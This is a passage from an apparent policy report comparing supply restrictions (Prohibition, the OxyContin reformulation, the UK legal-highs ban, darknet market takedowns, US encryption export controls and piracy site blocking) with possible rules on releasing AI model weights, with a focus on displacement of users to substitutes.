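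Later estimates were less favourable to the ban. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that it had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Buyers may not have cared much about price, or the ban may have made alcohol more attractive. Prices may also have risen less than expected because bootleggers paid no taxes and ignored regulations, and Miron found some evidence for this.

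Dills and Miron estimate that constitutional prohibition reduced cirrhosis, the liver disease that heavy drinking causes, by 10 to 20 per cent. Cirrhosis had begun to decline before 1920, so comparing the 1920s with earlier decades overstates the ban's effect. Cirrhosis is also an imperfect measure of drinking. Deaths can fall soon after people stop drinking, because the liver partly recovers, but may take years or decades to rise after people start drinking more. Most victims are heavy drinkers, so a ban could have kept many light drinkers sober without changing the death rate much.

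Mark Thornton, in a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that Americans' drinking was already falling before Prohibition and that they spent more on alcohol each year during Prohibition than before it. Becker and colleagues' model predicts higher spending when buyers respond weakly to price.

### OxyContin and the move to heroin

OxyContin is a painkiller that Purdue Pharma began selling in 1996. Each pill contains a large dose of the opioid oxycodone and releases it over 12 hours, but people who wanted a high could crush the original pill and get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping that pill and replaced it with one that was very hard to crush. The switch removed the most easily abused version of a popular drug from the whole country within days, though it was not a legal ban. By 2014 about 40 per cent fewer Americans reported misusing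 OxyContin.

The new pill reached every state at once, so there was no unaffected state to use as a comparison. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compares states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare, since the change should have mattered more where misuse was common. Heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in both groups before 2010, but starting the year after the change, they rose faster in the high-misuse states. For each percentage point by which the new pill cut OxyContin misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Extrapolated to the whole country, this would explain as much as 80 per cent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Total overdose deaths did not change, because the rise in heroin deaths offset the deaths that the new pill prevented.

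The extrapolation is the weakest step, because it assumes that national trends respond as differences between states do. The comparison between states is sturdier. Its result did not change when the study left out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely, or when it adjusted for state databases that track prescriptions. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general did not. Critics point out that heroin use was already growing before 2010. Alpert and colleagues agree that deaths had risen slowly since 2007, but say this does not explain such a sharp break in 2010.

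Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found in monthly data that heroin deaths turned upward in September 2010, one month after Purdue reformulated OxyContin. They also divided the states into four groups by oxycodone use and heroin deaths before the change, using heroin deaths as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy. After the change, deaths from heroin and other opioids combined grew more slowly in three of the groups, but not in the states with both high oxycodone use and an established heroin market.

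Evans and colleagues could not rule out that, nationally, every opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death. The pill may still have saved some lives, because they looked for a change in the overall trend and could have missed a small one.

Deaths stayed level even though most people who misused painkillers did not take up heroin. At the end of the period that Evans and colleagues studied, about ten times as many people misused painkillers as used heroin. The displacement rate was low, with only a small minority switching in any given period, but those who switched took a much deadlier drug. Evans and colleagues think the total number of people misusing either drug probably fell, so an analyst who looked only at the number of users would have called the new pill a success.

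In one survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment, a third reported replacing it with other drugs after the change. Of those, 70 per cent had moved to heroin, or about 23 per cent of the whole sample. Only 3 per cent of the sample said they had given up drugs altogether. The sample is small and includes only people who sought treatment, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

#### The legal substitute

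Some users first switched to Opana ER, a similar high-dose prescription opioid made by Endo that people could still crush. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* that Opana ER use roughly doubled in the 18 months after the OxyContin change, an increase equal to about 41 per cent of the fall in OxyContin use. In Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan the rise in Opana ER nearly matched the fall in OxyContin, while in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii it made up only about 3 per cent. Some of those who switched were patients taking the drug as prescribed.

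Endo released its own harder-to-crush version of Opana ER in February 2012 and had cut supplies of the old version by 99 per cent by April. States with high Opana ER use then had a second wave of heroin deaths. Graham and colleagues estimate that without Opana ER as a substitute in 2010, heroin deaths would have grown by up to 33 per cent less between 2009 and 2016 in states with the same initial OxyContin use. Restricting one product while leaving a close equivalent on sale therefore delayed part of the shift to heroin and may have made it worse.

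#### The longer run

In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2020) extended the comparison of states to 2017. They found that states with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, and from cocaine, which dealers often mixed with fentanyl. Total overdose deaths also rose over this longer period, although supporters of the new pill could reasonably have hoped that deaths would eventually fall as fewer people started misusing opioids.

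Powell and Pacula argue that the switch to heroin gave illegal suppliers more customers, and that suppliers in this larger market then developed new products. A hidden market can thus become more harmful per user as it grows, although the basic break-even formula treats harm per hidden unit as fixed. It is hard to know how much of the later rise the new pill caused, because many other things changed in the seven years after 2010. But for the link to be a coincidence, those other changes would have had to hit the states with high OxyContin misuse hardest.

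### Shops that stopped selling legal highs

The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 is the closest of these cases to a release rule, because it banned supply but left possession legal outside prisons. Before the Act, "head shops", which sell pipes and other drug equipment, openly sold new psychoactive substances, or "legal highs", which were synthetic drugs that imitated cannabis or stimulants but were not yet illegal. The Act banned the supply of all of them at once from 26 May 2016.

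The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales of the substances had ended and that 332 shops had closed or stopped selling them. The table gives figures for the last period before the Act and the first period after it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 to 59 who used the drugs in the past year, England and Wales | 244,000 | 143,000 |
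| People aged 16 to 24 who did so | 162,000 | 75,000 |
| Users who last got them from a shop | 25% | 13% |
| Users who last got them from a stranger | 2% | 8% |
| Adults in treatment for them in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 | 4,816 |
| Deaths involving them, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths involving them, Scotland | 125 | 304 |

Use fell again slightly the next year, to 121,000 people, half the number before the Act. The Home Office doubts that people just became less willing to admit using an illegal drug, because the drop came almost entirely from respondents who had admitted using other illegal drugs. It thinks higher prices and scarcer supplies mattered more than respect for the law. A Scottish drugs charity reported that synthetic cannabis had risen over three years from £7 to £12 a gram, and synthetic stimulants from £10 to £30.

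The figures are observational and have several limitations. The ban covered the whole country, so there was no comparison group, and police had been closing shops since 2015, before the ban began. The survey covered the previous 12 months, so the first "after" figure includes some use from before the ban. By then, its question about sources had also expanded to include nitrous oxide. The survey left out people in prison and most homeless people, who were among the heaviest users. In Scotland, most of the deaths also involved heroin or other drugs.

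People who kept using legal highs seem to have been worse off than those who stopped. One survey of drug workers found no change in use among vulnerable people in roughly half the areas it covered. In Scottish prisons, the share of inmates who said they had used the drugs inside rose from 11 to 18 per cent between 2015 and 2017, even though fewer had used them before arriving. Some users told researchers they had gone back to cannabis or heroin. National surveys showed no rise in other drug use in the first year, but so few people had used legal highs that even a large move to cannabis might not show up.

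Websites offer a rough measure of how sellers responded. The National Crime Agency had identified 104 ordinary websites selling the drugs from the UK. When the Act took effect, 68 closed or stopped selling the drugs, 17 (about 16 per cent) said they had moved elsewhere in the European Union, and 19 carried on. The agency had seven of those 19 suspended because they used British web addresses. It could not suspend the other 12, but only three of them were still active in August 2017. These counts do not measure how much each site sold.

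The rule closed most domestic suppliers, but buyers could also turn to existing foreign sites. Another study counted websites selling one synthetic cannabis product to British customers in March and June 2016. The number of sites with a stated UK location fell from 14 to 2, while the number of other sites rose from 33 to 36.

The Act also made the drugs harder to study. The Home Office runs an early warning system that tests samples to find new substances. Before the ban, it tested products from shops and websites. Afterwards, it relied on seized parcels, police and prison samples, and bins where festivalgoers could throw drugs away. It found eight new substances in the year before the ban and eight in the year after, but the Home Office warns against comparing the two figures because the sources had changed. Dealers also sold the drugs in plain bags instead of branded packets, so buyers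 knew less about what they were taking.

The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. A later review by Humphries (2022) was less favourable and contrasted politically convenient legislation with real reductions in harm. Whether the Act succeeded depends partly on how one weighs about 100,000 fewer users against worse problems in prisons and on the streets. It also depends on whether the Act caused the Scottish deaths, which the review could not determine.

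### Closing online drug markets

Cryptomarkets are websites where people buy and sell drugs under false names, usually paying in cryptocurrency. In November 2014 an international police action, Operation Onymous, closed many of them at once. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) tracked the trade before and after the operation and found that buyers and sellers adapted, so the damage was limited and did not last.

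In July 2017, the FBI's Operation Bayonet took down AlphaBay, a market that the FBI estimated had more than 200,000 customers and 40,000 sellers. Dutch police had secretly taken control of another large market, Hansa, and kept it open. *Lost in the Dream?*, by van Wegberg and Verburgh, reports that both forces expected AlphaBay's users to move to Hansa, where the police would be watching. IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) reports that the Dutch ran Hansa for 27 days, monitored about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses. Police closed Hansa on 20 July, 16 days after AlphaBay disappeared.

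For those 16 days, displacement made the trade easier for police to observe. Afterwards some of it moved again, to a third site, Dream Market. In *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues found that the number of users there nearly doubled to almost 16,000 in eight months, with a steep jump in July. That is an increase of about 8,000, far fewer than AlphaBay had lost. But the FBI and the researchers may not have counted users in the same way, and some customers would have gone to other markets, so the two numbers do not give a displacement rate.

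According to TNW (2017), 54 per cent of the sellers who moved to Dream Market kept the same username and encryption key, because their reputation with customers depended on them. Van Wegberg told TNW that this changed strikingly once police revealed the operation, and new sellers began to appear with no history. This fits Sanchirico's argument that enforcement encourages concealment. Police got a great deal of information from the operation, but sellers then had reason to make the next one harder.

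Hansa also supports Gomes's argument that a restriction works better if displaced users have a supervised place to go. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Hansa's users did not know they were being supervised, while a monitored AI service would have to disclose it, which might deter some of the people investigators most want to see.

### Potency and the fall in fentanyl deaths

The activist Richard Cowan coined the phrase "iron law of prohibition" in 1986 for the idea that stricter enforcement makes drugs stronger. Smugglers risk arrest for each package, so they prefer products that pack more doses into less space. Spirits are easier to hide than beer, and fentanyl than heroin. According to Scientific American, this is one reason fentanyl replaced heroin in the United States.

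The evidence that enforcement pushes users toward stronger drugs is mixed. After 2010, American users moved from pills of known strength to heroin and then to fentanyl. But Brandon del Pozo, a former police chief, told Scientific American that fentanyl spread from state to state no matter how hard local police fought it. If enforcement had caused the shift, fentanyl would probably have spread faster where policing was stricter.

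British legal highs also became stronger. Researchers in Manchester bought synthetic cannabis on the street that was up to 700 times as strong as what shops had sold. A Welsh laboratory that tests drugs for the public found 73 kinds after the ban, down from 128 the previous year, but a larger proportion were highly potent. But the same thing was happening in other countries, and the Home Office could not say how much the Act had contributed.

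The recent fall in American fentanyl deaths goes against the iron law. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold over 15 years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023, then fell by over a third by the end of 2024. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026) combines US and Canadian government data with Reddit posts and concludes that the supply had probably suffered a major disruption. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that fentanyl became scarcer and weaker, probably because China tightened control of the chemicals used to make it.

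The findings may differ because the effect depends on where in the supply chain the restriction falls. If police mainly threaten people who transport and sell a drug, a stronger version reduces their risk. If the ingredients run short, dealers dilute what they have, and the drug gets weaker. The studies do not test this explanation directly, but it fits both the rise of fentanyl and its later decline.

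Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* disputes the supply explanation, objecting that Reddit users are not typical of people who use drugs and that supply disruptions cause their own harms. The Cato Institute counts a supply shock as one possible cause, along with safer habits among users and wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses. Many of the people most at risk had also already died. But the shock extended across North America, and American treatment or policing would not easily explain a change in Canada.

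Northwestern University's *Reported 2025 drug overdose ‘spike’ was an illusion, new study finds* traces a reported jump in deaths in early 2025 to a statistical model that lagged behind the falling numbers. If real, the jump would have suggested that suppliers had recovered quickly. It is less certain whether the shortage will last. Jonathan Caulkins, a co-author of the fentanyl study, told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that traffickers can usually replace a shipment that police seize. Alpert and colleagues note that controls on methamphetamine ingredients raised prices only briefly, because makers switched to chemicals the rules did not cover.

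### How often crime moves

Drugs may be an unusually hard case, because addicted buyers have a strong reason to keep looking. In a 2009 review of 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, street lighting and security cameras, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers found displacement in 26 per cent of 574 checks for side effects and a diffusion of benefits in 27 per cent. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall calculation, the crime displaced was usually less than the crime prevented. A 2014 review by Shane Johnson, Guerette and Bowers also concluded that displacement is far from inevitable.

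These reviews are good evidence that not all discouraged activity moves elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about release rules, because most of the evaluations looked for displaced crime in nearby streets, so a burglar who turned to online fraud would usually have counted as a success. The reviews also mostly covered crimes that were impulsive or committed close to home, whereas people can use a downloaded model anywhere and switch to another website in minutes.

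### What carries over to AI

Reformulating OxyContin reduced its misuse partly because people use up their pills. Once Purdue stopped making the easily crushed version, people who wanted to crush their pills had to find something else. A company that hosts a model can similarly replace it on its servers, but once a model's weights are published, people can keep using their copies even after the company releases a safer version.

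The effect of restricting even a hosted model would depend on substitutes, as it did with OxyContin. Among states with high oxycodone use, combined opioid deaths slowed only where heroin was harder to find. Judging by Opana ER, a regulator should look for the nearest legal equivalent before restricting a single product. If a strong open-weight model can do the same task, many users of a restricted hosted model could switch to it within days.

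Training is more like making fentanyl from imported chemicals, because it depends on supplies that can be restricted. A leading new model needs thousands of specialised processors and a great deal of electricity, which few suppliers can provide and which are hard to hide. Controls on training could therefore delay the next generation of models, much as a shortage of ingredients may have made fentanyl less potent. They would have little effect on models that people already have and can fine-tune cheaply, and chip smuggling would make them less effective.

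The iron law of prohibition may work differently for AI, since hiding a large file is not much harder than hiding a small one. People who switch to running models on their own computers may have to use weaker ones, but a hidden service has little reason to keep safeguards that annoy its customers. The harm per user could therefore rise or fall.

Losing access to an AI model does not cause withdrawal symptoms, so casual users should give up sooner than people who depended on OxyContin. In that respect they resemble the young recreational users in Britain who stopped buying legal highs. Someone planning a fraud or a cyberattack has a stronger reason to keep looking for access.

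Drug researchers can also see when a policy fails. Death certificates name the substance involved, and all 50 American states collect them every month, which allowed Evans and colleagues to date the rise in heroin deaths to September 2010. No similar record exists for harm from AI models, so if visible use fell after a release rule, regulators would have no comparable data to check whether harm had fallen too.

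## The record of US encryption export controls

The closest American precedent for a rule on publishing model weights is the long effort to keep strong encryption from leaving the country. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Like model weights, it is a file that people can copy without using it up.

### Munitions, licences and short keys

Until late 1996, encryption products that kept information secret were on the US Munitions List, which covers weapons. Exporting one required a licence from the State Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, examined the products. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had requested, found that the controls had two purposes. The government wanted to delay the spread of strong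 encryption, though intelligence officials accepted that they could not prevent it for good. It also wanted to watch and influence the industry, and licence applicants had to show officials in detail what their products could do.

Applicants learned much less about the government than it learned about them. The State Department could take as long as it liked to decide on an application, and courts could not review its decisions. The reasons for a refusal were sometimes classified, so the applicant could not legally be told them. Companies avoided anything that officials might refuse, and some small ones left encryption out of their products.

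Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, mass-market programs could be exported under lighter rules than those for munitions if they used certain encryption methods with 40-bit keys. Each bit, or binary digit, doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one such key in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. That computer would have needed about 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, the length in the US government's own standard. The National Research Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

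Banks could export stronger encryption products for money transactions, and officials usually let American companies use them in their foreign offices. Most other foreign customers of American software got versions with short keys.

In an executive order dated November 15, 1996 (Federal Register, *Encryption Simplification*, 2008), President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but licensing continued. According to *Encryption Technology*, from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, companies could now export software with 56-bit keys only if they submitted plans for products with key recovery, a feature that lets someone other than the user retrieve the key. This concession was to last two years.

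### Code on the internet, on paper and in court

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Someone put it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies, which nobody could have recalled even by prosecuting Zimmermann. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had exported a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

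The law was also unclear about what counted as an export. If an American put a program on a public website and a foreigner copied it, either the upload or the download could have been the export, and the National Research Council's committee found no formal document that settled which. A 1994 State Department letter appeared to accept two arrangements. The site could admit only users in the United States and Canada, or it could keep the program in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, with a notice giving the current name and saying that the software was for Americans and Canadians only.

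In 1994, US officials told Philip Karn, a network engineer, that he could freely export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs, but that he needed a licence to export a diskette with the same programs. Supporters of the encryption program PGP took advantage of this difference by publishing its source code as printed books. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt a working program from them.

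The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption method and its code. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment generally forbids the government to require a licence before someone speaks. A district court agreed, first about the State Department's rules and then about the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed 2–1, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no right to a prompt decision or judicial review. The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The Supreme Court never took up the question. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* covers First Amendment challenges to both sets of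 rules.

Bernstein asked for permission and waited years for an answer, while PGP reached foreign users within months because whoever posted it did not ask. The licence requirement was poorly targeted because it was most effective against people who dealt openly with the government.

### Counting encryption products abroad

Critics argued that the controls were pointless if foreigners could buy equivalent encryption elsewhere. The argument had legal weight because the Commerce Department's rules generally required officials to consider whether foreign companies sold an equivalent product. In 1999, a supporter of the PROTECT Act told a U.S. Senate hearing that the bill would allow American products to be exported wherever foreign ones offered the same strength of encryption. The bill never became law, but it gave both sides a reason to care how many foreign products there were.

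Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting foreign encryption products in 1993. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated the count in three weeks. They posted a call for information to specialist mailing lists and read trade magazines, but found most of the new products through web searches. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the count long after the controls had eased. Readers of Schneier's security blog and newsletter identified about 600 of the products, and the rest came from Wikipedia, app stores and similar sources.

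| Count | Foreign products | US products | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Information Systems, December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 29 outside the US |
| Hoffman and colleagues, May 1999 | 805 | Not updated | 35 outside the US |
| Schneier and colleagues, February 2016 | 546 | 304 | 55 including the US |

Both surveys are incomplete, so their totals are minimums. Schneier and colleagues wrote that they could easily have found dozens more products, and they could not assign a country to 15 of the 865 they found. Hoffman and colleagues found 149 more foreign products than the 1997 count, but that count may have missed some that were already on sale. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobbying group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the 1999 work, and two of its five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. These ties do not make the numbers wrong, but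 the list of products is easier to check than the judgment that foreign products were about as good as American ones.

The National Research Council's committee had looked at the quality of foreign products three years earlier, using brochures and manuals that Trusted Information Systems had collected. Several products had serious flaws. A British one, for example, accepted a single character as a key. The committee did not think American security products were better on average. But Trusted Information Systems had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the more than 800 products on its list at the time, so the length of the list overstated what a foreign buyer could rely on.

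Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 survey showed that the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption worldwide. A count of the products that existed under the controls can't show that, because it doesn't measure how many would have existed without them. It also gives a program with a dozen users the same weight as a web browser with millions.

About 59 per cent of the products on the list were American in 1997, with the controls in force, and about 35 per cent were in 2016, 16 years after the government relaxed them. If controls were the main reason for foreign development, one would expect the American share to have risen. The two counts used different methods, and firms that started abroad in the 1990s might have kept an advantage. But very few products from the 1999 survey were still on the 2016 list, so the later foreign products mostly reflect the spread of programming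 skill and the internet.

The experience of individual companies is better evidence of displacement. Brokat, a German firm, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market, according to a 1998 government advisory report that Hoffman and colleagues quote. At most a tenth of its revenue came from encryption, so American companies had lost much more than encryption sales. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold WebSecure, which routed traffic around the 40-bit encryption in exported browsers and would have been unnecessary if those browsers had had strong encryption.

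American companies also moved work abroad. Hoffman and colleagues report that PGP's company, RSA and Sun bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, where they could ship products under looser rules. The National Research Council described another legal route, in which an American company sold a foreign partner the source code of a product without encryption, and the partner added the encryption. But the expertise that mattered was already international. Hoffman and colleagues wrote that "this is not a case of the technology slipping away", and pointed out that 10 of the 15 candidates for the next US government encryption standard came from abroad.

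Free software is even easier to move. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014. Others continued it in at least three versions, which Schneier and colleagues trace to France, Germany and Tanzania. A law that applied in only one of those countries would have left users two legal alternatives. Schneier and colleagues call such products "jurisdictionally agile".

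### What the controls achieved

Foreign encryption products were available but not necessarily widely used. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption. People could download separate encryption programs, but they used them less because they were less convenient than a feature built into a word processor or browser. Companies also hesitated to depend on free programs that came without technical support.

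The committee attributed only part of the delay to the controls. Few Americans used encryption either, though it was legal, so lack of interest must have caused some of the delay. The controls worked best on people who used whatever encryption came with their software, and could not affect the major foreign powers, which wrote their own.

The controls also left many Americans with weak encryption. Selling two versions of a product cost more than selling one, and about half of the sales of US information technology companies were abroad, so many companies sold the exportable version everywhere. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption in a box and one with weak encryption as a download, and many more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption, which American customers would have to replace if they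 wanted something stronger. The Federal Bureau of Investigation, which wanted to be able to read criminals' messages, told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption products sold at home, and counted this as a benefit.

The controls may have produced large intelligence gains. Their supporters told the committee that a significant fraction of the foreign communications intercepted was unencrypted. How much of that was due to the controls, and what the government learned from it, remains classified, so outsiders cannot estimate the gains. The committee still thought the public could judge the broad policy without access to the secrets. CDT's *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996), a summary by a civil liberties group, quotes the committee's view that classified information was "not particularly relevant" to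 the debate.

The costs were almost as hard to estimate. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, because the value of a lost sale depends on whether one counts only the encryption or the whole computer system that the customer bought from another seller. Its lowest estimate was a few hundred million dollars a year.

### FREAK and Logjam

Another problem appeared 15 years after the government relaxed the rules. In the 1990s, engineers built support for short "export-grade" keys into the protocols that protect web traffic, so that American servers could connect with exported browsers. Many servers kept support for these keys after the legal reason for it had gone. Administrators usually saw no harm in supporting old methods that some visitors might still need.

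In March 2015 researchers led from INRIA, the French computer science institute, announced FREAK, an attack in which someone who can interfere with a connection makes a modern browser and server fall back on a short key. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet every day to see which servers still accepted such keys:

| Servers | 3 March 2015 | 10 March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
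| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Million most popular domain names | 9.6% | 8.5% |

The US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission still had websites on the list after a week. These shares measure how many servers were open to the attack, because the scans did not look for actual attacks. The attack also required a particular kind of bug in the visitor's browser, which several of the biggest browsers had. OpenSSL, a free encryption library that Schneier and colleagues list under Australia, had one such bug, so software from outside the United States helped the American weakness persist. Adrian (2016) reports in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that the share of trusted servers accepting the FREAK keys had fallen to 1.8 per cent a year later.

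Researchers disclosed a related weakness, Logjam, in May 2015. It involved a different kind of export-grade key, which 8.5 per cent of the million most popular sites and 3.4 per cent of trusted servers accepted. They calculated in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that they could compromise connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular secure sites. Browser makers responded by rejecting short keys.

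Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the controls before engineers designed the web protocol of 1996. That is probably true, but FREAK also depended on mistakes by browser makers and on thousands of organisations leaving an obsolete option switched on. Adrian's broader lesson is that engineers cannot assign encryption by nationality, because the same servers carry everyone's traffic. Any estimate of the controls' costs made in 2001 would have left out weaknesses such as FREAK.

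### From licences to notification

The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) describe the change as the outcome of a long struggle between the computer industry and the government, which the industry regarded as a victory. They were not neutral, since both worked for Sun and Diffie had helped invent the kind of encryption that makes secure web traffic possible.

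Commercial products still faced some supervision. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office in charge of the controls, lists a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations. The government had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from most foreigners, but it expected to know what companies were selling.

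Publishers of open-source encryption had much less to do. Under the January rule, as printed in the Federal Register (2000), they could comply by emailing the government the source code or its web address by the time they first exported it. People who later used the code did not have to report anything, and foreign products built from it needed no review. An October amendment in the Federal Register (2000) extended the same treatment to free, ready-to-run programs compiled from that code.

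Only days before the reform, *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations* (Hecker, 2000) explained the old rules to American programmers who wanted to work on open-source encryption, and advised anyone who planned to distribute such software to consult a lawyer. After the reform, a volunteer could comply in a few minutes by sending one email, so developers had little reason to move a project abroad or publish anonymously.

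In terms of the break-even formula, the new rule displaced almost no activity from the visible channel, but it also gave up deterrence. Officials knew where to find the code and could read and test it, but they could not stop anyone from publishing it, and they learned nothing about who used it. Licensing had given them more detail about each product, including unpublished ones, but only from companies willing to apply.

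The duty is now narrower still. Under the current rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which succeeded the Bureau of Export Administration, published encryption source code is outside the export regulations, and only publishers of "non-standard cryptography" have to send an email first. Non-standard cryptography broadly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, guidance for open-source developers, describes the same two conditions. Most open-source projects use standard methods, so since 2021 they have had nothing to report. The change suggests that the government saw little value in notices about well-known methods in code it could find with a search engine.

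### How far the comparison with model weights holds

The 2026 debate over open weights repeats much of the argument about encryption. Tony Peng's point that weights spread around the world in minutes resembles the National Research Council's 1996 observation that one copy of a piece of software taken abroad could be used to make an unlimited number of others. Mark MacCarthy's reply, that most people get models from a few large platforms within reach of US law, also has support in the encryption record. In the 1990s, most people used whatever encryption came with their browser rather than seeking out PGP.

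The controls' effect on those ordinary users was mostly harmful, because encryption protects the person who uses it. The controls left shoppers and businesses with weaker security to keep stronger security from some intelligence targets. A capable AI model can also help its user attack other people, so a rule that stops casual users may prevent harm. Such a rule may also slow defenders, as in Commey's model, and the encryption record can't show which effect would be larger.

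Weights are also much harder to produce than encryption code. The National Research Council noted that an encryption method could cross a border in a letter or in someone's head, and a competent programmer could then turn it into software. Someone who knows how a leading model works still has to pay to train one. A country that keeps weights unpublished can therefore delay foreigners more effectively than one that kept encryption programs at home, until a foreign laboratory publishes something similar. That delay may be short, since open models now trail closed ones in cyber skills by a few months.

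Hardware gives regulators a second advantage in controlling AI. The National Research Council thought governments could control encryption hardware in roughly the same way as traditional munitions, but not encryption software. Encryption programs in the 1990s ran on ordinary personal computers, but the largest AI models do not, so controls on processors can still affect who uses them.

The legal position is less settled for weights than it became for code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections anyway. The appeals judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, which nobody does with weights, and they limited their ruling to source code. Printing the weights,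 as was done with PGP's code, would also be impractical. At 1,000 weights to a page, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would take up 405 million pages.

The US government has so far treated published weights much as it came to treat published code. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The department abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it did restrict foreigners' access to some AI models, but these were models that Anthropic hosted and could still withdraw.

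A notification rule for open weights would impose little burden and would probably drive little activity out of sight. Officials would learn little from a notice about a famous model on Hugging Face, for the same reason that notices about standard encryption became pointless. Notices could be more useful for obscure fine-tunes with unusual abilities, the nearest equivalent to non-standard cryptography, if someone could define them clearly enough for a hobbyist to know when to send the email. People who wanted to hide a dangerous model would not report it.

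## Traffic data from websites that were closed or blocked

Web traffic data can help show how many people switched to an alternative, which a count of foreign encryption products cannot do. Measurement companies follow the same people's browsing for months, so when a court, a law or a company cuts off a website, researchers can check whether its users went elsewhere or gave up.

### Blocking one piracy site or many

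British courts can order internet providers to block sites that help people watch films illegally. The first big target was The Pirate Bay, the country's most popular piracy site, which had a reported 3.7 million users when providers blocked it in May 2012. Courts added 19 video piracy sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The films stayed online, and users could still reach them through another piracy site, a copy of the blocked site at a new address, or a virtual private network (VPN), a service that makes users appear to be in another place.

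In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), Danaher, Hersh and colleagues studied all three rounds of blocking. The blocks covered almost every internet user in the country, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so the researchers tested whether people who had used the blocked sites heavily changed their habits more than light users.

| Visits to | After 1 site (2012) | After 19 sites (2013) | After 53 sites (2014) |
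|---|---|---|---|
| Other piracy sites | Rose | Fell for file-hosting sites, but not for BitTorrent sites | Fell |
| VPN sites | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| Paid streaming services | No lasting change | Rose | Rose |

The two larger rounds of blocking raised affected users' visits to paid streaming services by 7 to 12 per cent. In 2014, among people who had not been visiting a paid service, heavy users of the blocked sites were more likely than light users to start.

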